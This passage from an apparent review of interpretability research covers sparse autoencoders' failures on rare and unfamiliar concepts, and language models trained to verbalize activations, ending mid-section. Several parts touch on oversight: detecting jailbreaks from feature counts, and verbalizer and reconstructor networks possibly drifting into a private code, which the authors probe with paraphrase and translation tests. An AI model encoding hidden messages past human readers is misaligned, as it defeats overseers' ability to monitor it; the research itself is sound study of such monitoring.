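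More data did not help the SAEs much. With 100 concepts, going from 100 to 1,000 training examples raised the correlation score of sparse coding from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and TopK SAEs leveled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the dictionary or the encoder was at fault by keeping each SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. In the main comparison, the correlation scores stayed between roughly 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. The SAEs had learned the wrong directions, and with 5,000 concepts the similarity between learned and true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35, where 1 is an exact match. The encoders also did badly. For example, the ReLU encoder activated about 120 features when ten concepts were present, and only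 about one of those features was correct.

The swap helped somewhat when the penalty λ was better chosen. With 5,000 concepts, it raised the score of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, while FISTA with the true dictionary reached 0.95. Better inference therefore closed 0.15 of the gap of about 0.70, and the remaining 0.55 came from the dictionary.

TopK was an exception when there were 100 concepts. Its directions were close to the true ones (0.93), and its dictionary supported a score of 0.87 on new combinations, but only about half of the features its encoder selected were correct, so the encoder seems to have been the weaker part.

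Sparse coding also failed to learn a good dictionary for 5,000 concepts, with a similarity of about 0.25. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem. But these runs used only 5,000 training examples, so a typical concept was active in about ten of them. A lack of data may explain some of the failure at large sizes.

They then compared the methods on two language models, using eight text classification tasks such as identifying the topic of a news story. A classifier received the raw activations, the SAE's codes or the codes from sparse coding with its own dictionary. The table shows average accuracy.

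| Language model | Directions in dictionary | Raw activations | SAE | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the raw activations on six. The advantage over raw activations is less than two texts in a thousand on both models, which hardly justifies the extra computation for classification alone. The results show that per-input search works with a dictionary of realistic size, but they don't show whether it handles new combinations of concepts in real text, because no public benchmark holds such combinations back.

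### How the two studies fit together

The two studies, which share David Klindt as an author, measure different errors. O'Neill and colleagues show that the encoder falls short even when the dictionary is perfect. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that when the dictionary is badly wrong, even a much better search can't find the right concepts. An SAE can have both problems, and fixing the encoder after training addresses only the first.

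The two errors also interact during training, as Vafaii and colleagues point out. Training adjusts the dictionary to suit the encoder's codes. If the encoder keeps missing a concept, training does little to correct that concept's direction in the dictionary, and a wrong direction makes the concept harder to detect. The synthetic experiments of O'Neill and colleagues fit this account, since the MLP encoders ended up with better dictionaries as well as better codes. The one-step encoder may therefore be partly responsible for the dictionary's errors, which are the larger fault in a finished SAE.

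One remedy is to start sparse coding from a dictionary that an SAE has already learned. With 100 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues started from a TopK SAE's dictionary and reached a score of 0.94 within five rounds of dictionary updates. Starting from random directions took about 50 rounds. With 5,000 or more concepts, starting from the SAE's dictionary no longer led to a good dictionary.

Vafaii and colleagues instead remove the encoder. Their method, BeFOND, infers each code in repeated steps and compensates for rare concepts, which give the dictionary fewer chances to learn. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B with about 524,000 features. Using the single best feature for each task, BeFOND detected concepts with 78.9 percent accuracy, compared with 77.4 percent for Google DeepMind's released SAEs for the same model. It also scored higher, 0.827 against 0.756, on an intervention test that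 changes one attribute in the model's activations and checks that the others stay the same. BeFOND trained on 50 million tokens and the released SAEs on 8 billion.

Another per-input method in the same comparison, which updated its dictionary with a standard optimizer, did worse than the SAEs on both tests, at 75.1 percent and 0.685, so solving for each input separately does not guarantee better features. BeFOND also needs more computation per token than an SAE, both in training and in use, so using less data does not reduce its total computation by the same proportion.

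## What do sparse autoencoders miss outside their training data?

An SAE can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, and it has a further weakness with concepts that were rare or absent in its training data. Training lowers an average error, and a concept affects that average only as often as it occurs. Suppose a rare concept has a direction r of length 1, and the closest direction in the dictionary, u, has a similarity of 0.8 to it (r · u = 0.8). The SAE can rebuild r as 0.8u, which leaves a squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, giving the concept its own feature would lower the average loss by

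(how often the concept occurs) × 0.36.

That is 0.0036 for a concept that appears in one token per 100, and 0.00000036 for one that appears in one token per million. Since the dictionary can hold only a limited number of features, the common concept gets one and the rare concept usually doesn't. When the rare concept does appear, the SAE's code represents it partly as u, which stands for something else, and the rest goes into the reconstruction error.

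Even frequent concepts may not get separate features if they always appear together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions. The usual sparsity penalty is also lower when they are merged. If their directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, two separate features have a total strength of 2, while one feature along their sum has a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If one concept later appears alone, the merged feature is active at 0.71 and leaves half of the squared length unexplained.

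Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs miss rare concepts, using synthetic activations made from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 directions, enough for every concept. When all concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. When their frequencies ranged from about one in 16 to one in 300,000, it recovered 43 percent, almost all of them common ones. Three other designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, but they also recovered almost nothing when all concepts were equally common, so rarity can't be the whole explanation for their results.

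The reconstruction scores showed little sign of this. All four designs had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.71 in the uneven test. FVE is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

More training data helps, but features improve much more slowly than reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, one SAE scored 0.993 for preserving the model's text predictions, against 0.995 for the full version. But for BatchTopK, a TopK variant that applies its limit across a whole batch, only 2 percent of features closely matched one in the full version. The share rose to 17 percent at 25 million tokens and 29 percent at 50 million. Part of the mismatch may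 come from ordinary differences between training runs.

The choice of data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were far apart instead of drawing them at random. The resulting features were easier to describe in words in 79 percent of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse.

### Features against plain probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled raw activations to detect one concept. It doesn't use the SAE's dictionary, so it can detect a concept in the activations whether or not the SAE has a feature for it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on raw activations with probes on SAE features across 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B and Google DeepMind's SAEs for it. The SAE probes were linear classifiers that used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed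 most between the two classes.

One study tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to five ordinary classification methods improves results when researchers use validation data to pick the best method for each task. SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. They also gave no overall benefit when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

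To test distribution shift, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight of the tasks and tested them on altered examples, such as translated sentences or questions about cartoon characters instead of historical figures. The plain probes did better overall. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French text, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. That could happen if the SAE's training text contained little French, though this experiment can't confirm it.

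Another possible explanation is that the SAE probes relied on irrelevant features that happened to predict the label in training. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the top-ranked one. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a logical entailment task. These gains were far too small to make up for the drop, so the relevant features themselves had failed to generalize to the shifted data.

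Sometimes the right feature exists but the usual search doesn't find it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected features using 2,000 questions about short passages, then tested them on four other datasets, including equations with missing variables and questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people. On the passage questions, the best features were about 80 percent accurate and a linear probe was about 90 percent accurate.

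Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several features and the probe did well on equations. At the later of the two layers tested, some features also did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly, but the features did poorly on yes-or-no questions. At the earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good features for all three, but these were not the ones they had selected on the original data. Finding them took labeled examples from the new domain, which could also be used to train a new probe. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original data but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere.

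### Different seeds and random networks

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random weights its training starts from, which should not happen if it were finding the model's own list of concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the encoder weights and the dictionary directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 is identical. By this measure, 42 percent of features were shared for an SAE with about 33,000 features on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30 percent for one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

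When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Rarely active features tended to recur least, though some frequently active ones were also unique to one SAE. Some of the unique features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, and larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs.

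*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) gives a more reassuring account, based on 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and more often represented word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

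The unstable features of different runs also lay in much the same region of activation space. The SAEs seem to have divided this region differently, so any one feature from it depends partly on the random seed. Pooling features from several runs and keeping the most stable ones produced an SAE with nearly the usual FVE. However, averages over ordinary text don't measure how much the unstable features matter on unusual text, where they may be active more often.

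A plausible description of a feature is also weak evidence that the target model learned the concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies SAEs to language models with random weights as a control. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the features can still receive plausible automatic explanations. These models have learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations, so a feature can reflect patterns in the text alone.

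Korznikov and colleagues instead left the language model unchanged and randomized part of the SAE. They froze the dictionary directions at random values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, they let training change each dictionary direction but kept its similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

This third version came close to fully trained SAEs on every test. With about 160 active features, its FVE was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for one fully trained design, and its score for how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for another. But this version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept perpendicular to that point, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions.

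The fully fixed dictionary, a stricter control, gave mixed results. It matched a trained SAE at detecting concepts with one feature (both scored 0.70), which suggests that among 73,728 random directions, some will fit a given concept by luck. But its FVE was only 0.58, and it scored 0.57 to 0.62 on an editing test where trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. So training adds something, but single-feature detection is a poor way to measure it.

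### Where SAE features helped

In vision, SAE features have sometimes improved performance on data that differs from the training data. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, 2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet photographs for three image models: DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet. They then trained linear classifiers on either the original activations or the SAE codes and tested them on four kinds of unfamiliar image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

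| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE | ResNet | ResNet with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Unusually hard photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Artistic renditions | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

SAE codes helped in only five of the 12 comparisons by Olson and colleagues, who nonetheless conclude that SAEs improve generalization. The largest change was a loss of almost nine points on artistic renditions. The gains for DINOv2 on the other three sets are still evidence that SAE features don't always transfer worse. An SAE without a sparsity penalty performed much like the original activations, so the gains probably didn't come from the larger number of features alone.

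Kantamneni and colleagues also found one advantage of SAEs for language models. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the panel more often than a plain probe did. SAE training uses no labels, so wrong labels could affect only the choice of feature.

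Another option is to train an SAE on just the domain of interest. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) did this for GPT-2 with 2,000 sentences of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where the right next word is "Mary". With only 1,024 features, the SAE reached an FVE of 0.998, and each of the 16 names in the data had a feature that was strongly active when that name was the answer.

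Names outside the training data had no feature of their own. One feature was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, and another for both Lucy and Emma. When the sentences were reworded, the original name features remained strongly active, but removing one lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 before (in logits, the model's raw scores). The study covered only ten features, but it shows that a feature can still detect a concept after losing much of its influence on the output.

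### Can an SAE warn that an input is unfamiliar?

If unfamiliar concepts end up in the reconstruction error or spread across unrelated features, both effects could serve as a warning. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine them into an "energy score":

F = ‖a − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median reconstruction error on the training data and pᵢ is how often feature i was active there. The second term gives rare features more weight. A feature that was active half of the time adds nothing, and one that was active once in 1,000 activations adds 6.9 times its current strength.

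The main test used a small language model trained only on children's stories without typos. Adding a typo to every word activated nearly 30 percent more features. The energy score separated clean stories from ones with typos in 80 percent of their words almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. With typos in 20 percent of words, the AUC was 0.815. Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far an activation lies from the training data, scored lower, at 0.982 and 0.762. Retraining the SAE with other seeds gave nearly identical results, even though many individual features changed.

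The signal was weaker in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the scores of clean and altered stories overlapped more, probably because Llama had seen many typos in training. Suresh and colleagues also used the number of active features to distinguish successful jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) from failed ones. This was right about 68 percent of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

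Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. One threshold in the stories experiment caught 99.8 percent of texts with heavy typos and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of clean ones. If one text in 1,000 were unfamiliar, 100,000 texts would produce about 100 correct warnings and 2,300 false ones. That many false warnings may be acceptable when choosing which explanations to check by hand, but not when discarding explanations automatically.

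The score also doesn't distinguish inputs that are unfamiliar to the target model from inputs that are unfamiliar only to the SAE. Llama's SAE was trained on chat conversations, so a high score might only mean that the input is unfamiliar to the SAE. This hardly matters to someone reading the explanations, because the features deserve less trust in either case.

A low score is harder to interpret. If the rare concept at the start of this section had a similarity of 0.99 to an existing direction, the squared error would be only 0.02, and the SAE's code would show the wrong concept with almost no warning. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic SAEs likewise missed most concepts despite an FVE of 0.71. The score also wasn't designed to detect a loss of influence like the one Munigety measured. It can make some failures manageable, mainly those where the input is very unlike the training data, but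 a low score doesn't guarantee that the features are right.

If a warning is correct and labeled examples are available, a plain probe is the remedy that takes the least work. Without labeled examples, someone has to train an SAE on data that includes the new material. An SAE trained from scratch is likely to have many features that differ from the old one's, so people would also have to interpret and test much of the dictionary again.

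## How is a language model trained to describe another model's activations?

Language models now do much of the interpreting of an SAE's dictionary, using a method first applied to neurons. A neuron is a single unit of a network that outputs one number for each token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages that showed a neuron's activity at each token and write a short label for the neuron. Given only the label and a passage, GPT-4 then predicted the activity at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activity.

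The table uses a five-word passage to compare two labels for a hypothetical neuron that responds to cities, and most strongly to Paris.

| Word | True activity | Predicted from "names of cities" | Predicted from "the city of Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| flew | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Correlation with true activity | | 0.84 | 0.94 |

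The narrower label gets the higher score although it misses Rome, because correlation depends mostly on the largest values.

According to OpenAI's summary under the same title, the project labeled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the best-scoring 0.6 percent and found that even these had a precision of only 0.64, so when a label implied that the neuron should be active, it was inactive more than a third of the time. The labels also describe only the text that makes a neuron active, not the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on periods could help capitalize the next word or count sentences.

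Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which a short label can't cover. SAE features tend to be more uniform, so researchers began to label those instead. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded where each feature was active in 10 million tokens of text. They then showed Llama 3.1 70B forty short excerpts per feature, with the activating tokens highlighted, and asked for a label. Labels based on only the strongest examples tend to be precise but miss weaker uses, while labels based on an even sample from all levels of strength can be too vague. Features that were never active in the sample got no label, and in one SAE with 131,000 features, these made up 15 percent.

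To score a label, Paulo and colleagues asked a language model whether the feature would be active anywhere in a given passage. This takes less computation than predicting a value for every token, so they could include many passages in which the feature is inactive, which make up more than 99.99 percent of all passages for a typical feature. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

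Some features are easier to label by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one with no clear pattern in the text that activated it, but strengthening it made the model produce words about reputation. They therefore also scored labels by intervention, checking whether a label fit the text the model wrote when they strengthened the feature.

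This approach uses an ordinary language model, with no training for the task, to label features one at a time. To interpret a single activation, someone still has to combine the labels of all its active features, often dozens. The verbalizers in the rest of this section take the whole activation as input and describe it directly.

### Asking a model about an activation

The simplest verbalizer is the target model itself, with no further training. The Patchscopes and SelfIE methods give the model a prompt containing a placeholder word, replace the placeholder's activation with the one to be explained, and let the model continue the text. This can work because every layer reads from and adds to the same running vector, so other layers can partly process an activation from the middle of the network.

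But the model never received such an input in training, and the results are fragile. SelfIE is so sensitive to the scale of the activation that Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried five scales and kept the best result. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), a similar method produced repetitive text on 100 of 500 attempts. When prompted directly for a document's topic, the model responded that the document was empty.

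Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained the model for the task instead. Each training example starts with an instruction, such as to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, followed by a conversation. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, another language model writes the instruction together with a question and an answer about it. The question might be how the assistant engages the user, and the answer that it presents logical paradoxes. The target model reads the conversation, and the verbalizer receives some of the resulting activations along with the question. Training makes the right answer more likely:

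L = −ln p(answer | activations, question).

Sometimes the verbalizer receives activations only from the part of the conversation after the instruction. It then has to detect the instruction's effect on those activations, because it can't copy the instruction from the activations of the words that state it.

The answers still come from the text, though, so if an instruction has no effect on the target model, the training data will usually describe the instruction anyway. *Doc2LoRA* also reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model. Several other groups have trained working verbalizers on the same data, so the problem was probably in the release, not the approach.

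### Activation oracles

LatentQA's data covers a narrow range of questions. Karvonen and colleagues tried to train a verbalizer, which they call an activation oracle, to answer almost any question about an activation, including kinds of question absent from its training data. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. In the open models, training changes only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter.

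The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder per activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, each activation v goes into its placeholder's position by addition:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where h is the vector already at that position and ‖h‖ is its length. If h has length 10 and v has length 300, the oracle shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. The same oracle can therefore accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without anyone adjusting the scale. LatentQA replaces h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that after the second layer, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew about 100,000-fold during training. Replacement can work at an earlier point, however, and their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 used it.

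The training mixture has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions (LatentQA's data) | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Seven yes-or-no classification tasks | 336,000 | Is this sentiment positive? |
| Prediction of nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before these activations? |

The last task needs no labels, because any text contains the answers. The oracle never has to predict the tokens that the activations come from, so it has to extract what the activations retain about earlier text or imply about later text. Most examples for the classification tasks provide only one activation, because with activations from a whole passage, the oracle could often recover the text and classify that.

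To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. The first oracle's examples were all questions about instructions and classification tasks. For the second, 60 percent of the examples were predicting nearby text. It was therefore trained on far fewer questions with labeled answers, but it still did better on most tests. Training on the full million examples improved results further. Across 12 combinations of target model and test, the full mixture was best in ten and within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

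Training on more varied data also made the oracle's accuracy less sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step). In one test, the oracle had to identify the gender that a model had learned to assume its user has. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's data was right 91 percent of the time with the best learning rate but 65 percent with the second best. An oracle trained on the full mixture had similar accuracy at almost every learning rate.

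Oracles pretrained heavily on text prediction can also fail to answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pretrained oracles on up to three million text-prediction examples before training them to answer questions. On one test, those with two or three million examples ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. Simple changes in a question's wording also raised or lowered their oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points. The question-answering training used only LatentQA's data, which probably made both problems worse.

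### Answers that pass through a few concepts

An activation oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by putting a narrow channel between the activation and the verbalizer. An encoder like the one in a TopK SAE scores each activation against 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the 16 highest scores. A decoder, which is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, receives only those concepts and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

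In the first of two training stages, the encoder and decoder learn together from web text cut into stretches of 48 tokens. The target model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder turns its activations on tokens 17 to 32 into concepts, and the decoder uses those concepts to predict the last 16 tokens. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as marital status. The examples for this stage improve on LatentQA's by including only conversations in which the target model's own answers to several questions fit the assumption, so the labels depend partly on the model's behavior.

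Many concepts tend to fall out of use during training. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of them stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. Huang and colleagues added a loss term that nudges unused concepts toward activations they already partly match, which kept more than 90 percent of concepts in use.

The narrow channel did little harm on questions about users' age and gender, which were not in the training data; with enough pretraining, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA verbalizer that saw the full activations. A decoder that had to use the features of an ordinary SAE did poorly, so it matters that the two parts learn together. But on some harder tasks, the channel lost important information. When the target model was about to comply with one type of jailbreak, removing the channel more than tripled how often the decoder reported the harmful request.

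With little training data, automatic labels predicted the activity of the encoder's concepts better than that of SAE features, but past about 36 million tokens, SAEs with 50 active features did better. The concepts improved with more data, but only slightly beyond 72 million tokens. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions leveled off in the same way. Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting text may be too easy a task for the encoder to keep learning new concepts from it.

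The main attraction is that a reader can trace a surprising answer to the concepts behind it. The target model refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but the decoder attributed the refusals to legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal or formal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support for the decoder's answer. The support is weak because the same label begins with tokens like a period, so the concept may have been active on punctuation instead.

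The labels can also differ from what the decoder uses the concepts for. In one example, the decoder had to identify the user as male, and the relevant concepts were labeled as being about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which did not appear in the conversation. The decoder had presumably learned to treat both concepts as signs that the user is male. Joint training allows this, just as it allowed maskers and predictors to develop a shared code. The design guarantees that an answer depends only on the listed concepts, but their labels may still be wrong.

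### Learning from experiments on the target model

Li and colleagues used experiments on the target model to produce the training answers for three kinds of question, so the answers describe the model's computation as well as its input. This is amortization by imitation, with a language model as the explainer.

- What makes a feature active? The training answers are existing labels for SAE features, and the explainer receives the feature's direction as an input.
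- What happens if an activation changes? The target model reads "Paris is the capital of", but with one activation taken from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the output changes, and to what.
- What happens without part of the input? The target model answers a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: B" at the end. The explainer predicts the effect of removing the hint.

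Llama-3.1-8B learned to explain its own features quite well. On features that were not in the training data, its labels scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the existing labels, compared with 58.5 for copying the label of the most similar training feature and 40 for the best of the five SelfIE attempts. Its labels were even slightly better than the training labels at predicting when a feature is active. This resembles the result for noisy Shapley values, where an explainer could average out random errors in its training data.

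The explainer needed little training data. Trained on 1,024 features per layer, less than 1 percent of the total, it reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores.

The next table shows how often an explainer predicted the exact result of an experiment on Qwen3-8B.

| Experiment | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
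| Remove a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training made by far the largest difference, but a model also explained itself better than another model explained it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's privileged access to its own internals. For features, a simpler explanation may be that the explainer can read the target model's activations more easily when its own have a similar form. The closely related Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, but it improved a lot after Li and colleagues trained a conversion between the two models' activations.

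That explanation can't apply to the hint experiment, because the explainer there reads only text. The trained copy of Qwen may still process the question much as the original does, with and without the hint, and be able to compare the two cases. Li and colleagues advise checking such answers against real experiments when the stakes are high.

### Natural language autoencoders

All of the verbalizers described so far are trained on questions with known answers or on text to predict. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no known answers for its main stage of training, because training scores a description by whether a second network can rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the method, which uses three copies of one language model. The first, the target model, never changes. The second, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text.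 The third, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation, multiplied by a large constant, replaces the embedding of a placeholder in the prompt, the vector that represents the placeholder at the model's input. The constant is typically close to the length of the longer activations at the activation's layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers nearly unchanged and reaches the layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities.

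The reconstructor has only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and the reconstruction is computed from its activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this activation comes from reading a prompt that contains a description, so it still has to be converted into an estimate of the original activation. The conversion multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant.

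A copy of the target model produces nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they train the verbalizer and the reconstructor on written summaries. They cut passages off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each cut-off passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. For a passage about Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", the list includes the need to complete the name "Joseon" and the style of a formal chronicle. These lists serve as the summaries. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

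Claude wrote these summaries by guessing what a language model computes, without seeing the activation. The summaries affect the later results, since the NLA's descriptions keep their style of short paragraphs with topic headings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

**Joint training.** After the warm start, the two parts train together to minimize the average squared error

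L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ],

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstruction. Each step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description, and measure the error.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error on these descriptions.
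5. Adjust the verbalizer to make descriptions with low error more likely.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the activation as the target. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning for the same reason INVASE does, because choosing a token is all-or-nothing, like a hard mask. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose four descriptions of an activation have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.3, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the other two about the same. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-8B with groups of eight descriptions and 500 rounds of training.

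Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the reward. They added it because a few unusually long activations in Gemma-3-27B caused huge errors. Scaling every activation to length 1 has since fixed that problem. In informal experiments, training without the logarithm was slower, but the descriptions were much better written at the same level of accuracy.

**Keeping the text readable.** Nothing in L requires the text to make sense to a person. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, as a masker and predictor can. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The reward for the verbalizer therefore includes a penalty:

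reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β × Σ p ln(p/q).

Here q is the probability that the verbalizer gave to a possible next token after the warm start, p is the probability it gives now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when p and q are equal for every token.

For example, suppose the verbalizer chooses between two tokens. If training raises the probability of a sensible word from 30 percent to 50 percent, the sum is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.09. If it raises the probability of a nonsense token from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, the sum is 2.76, about 30 times as much. The verbalizer can therefore still change its choice of ordinary words with little penalty, but a strange word has to improve the reconstruction a great deal to outweigh its penalty.

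The penalty can't rule out a subtler code made of ordinary words, such as one that depends on the order of the snippets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and this effect did not grow over training. This is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. However, the writing got steadily worse, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough training would produce a private code.

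A second shortcut would be to write out the passage the target model was reading, since the reconstructor could then recompute the activation. The descriptions sometimes quote the passage, but they can't reproduce all of it because they are limited to about 500 tokens and many activations come from longer texts.

### How good the reconstructions are, and what they cost

The FVE compares the loss with the error of always guessing the average activation:

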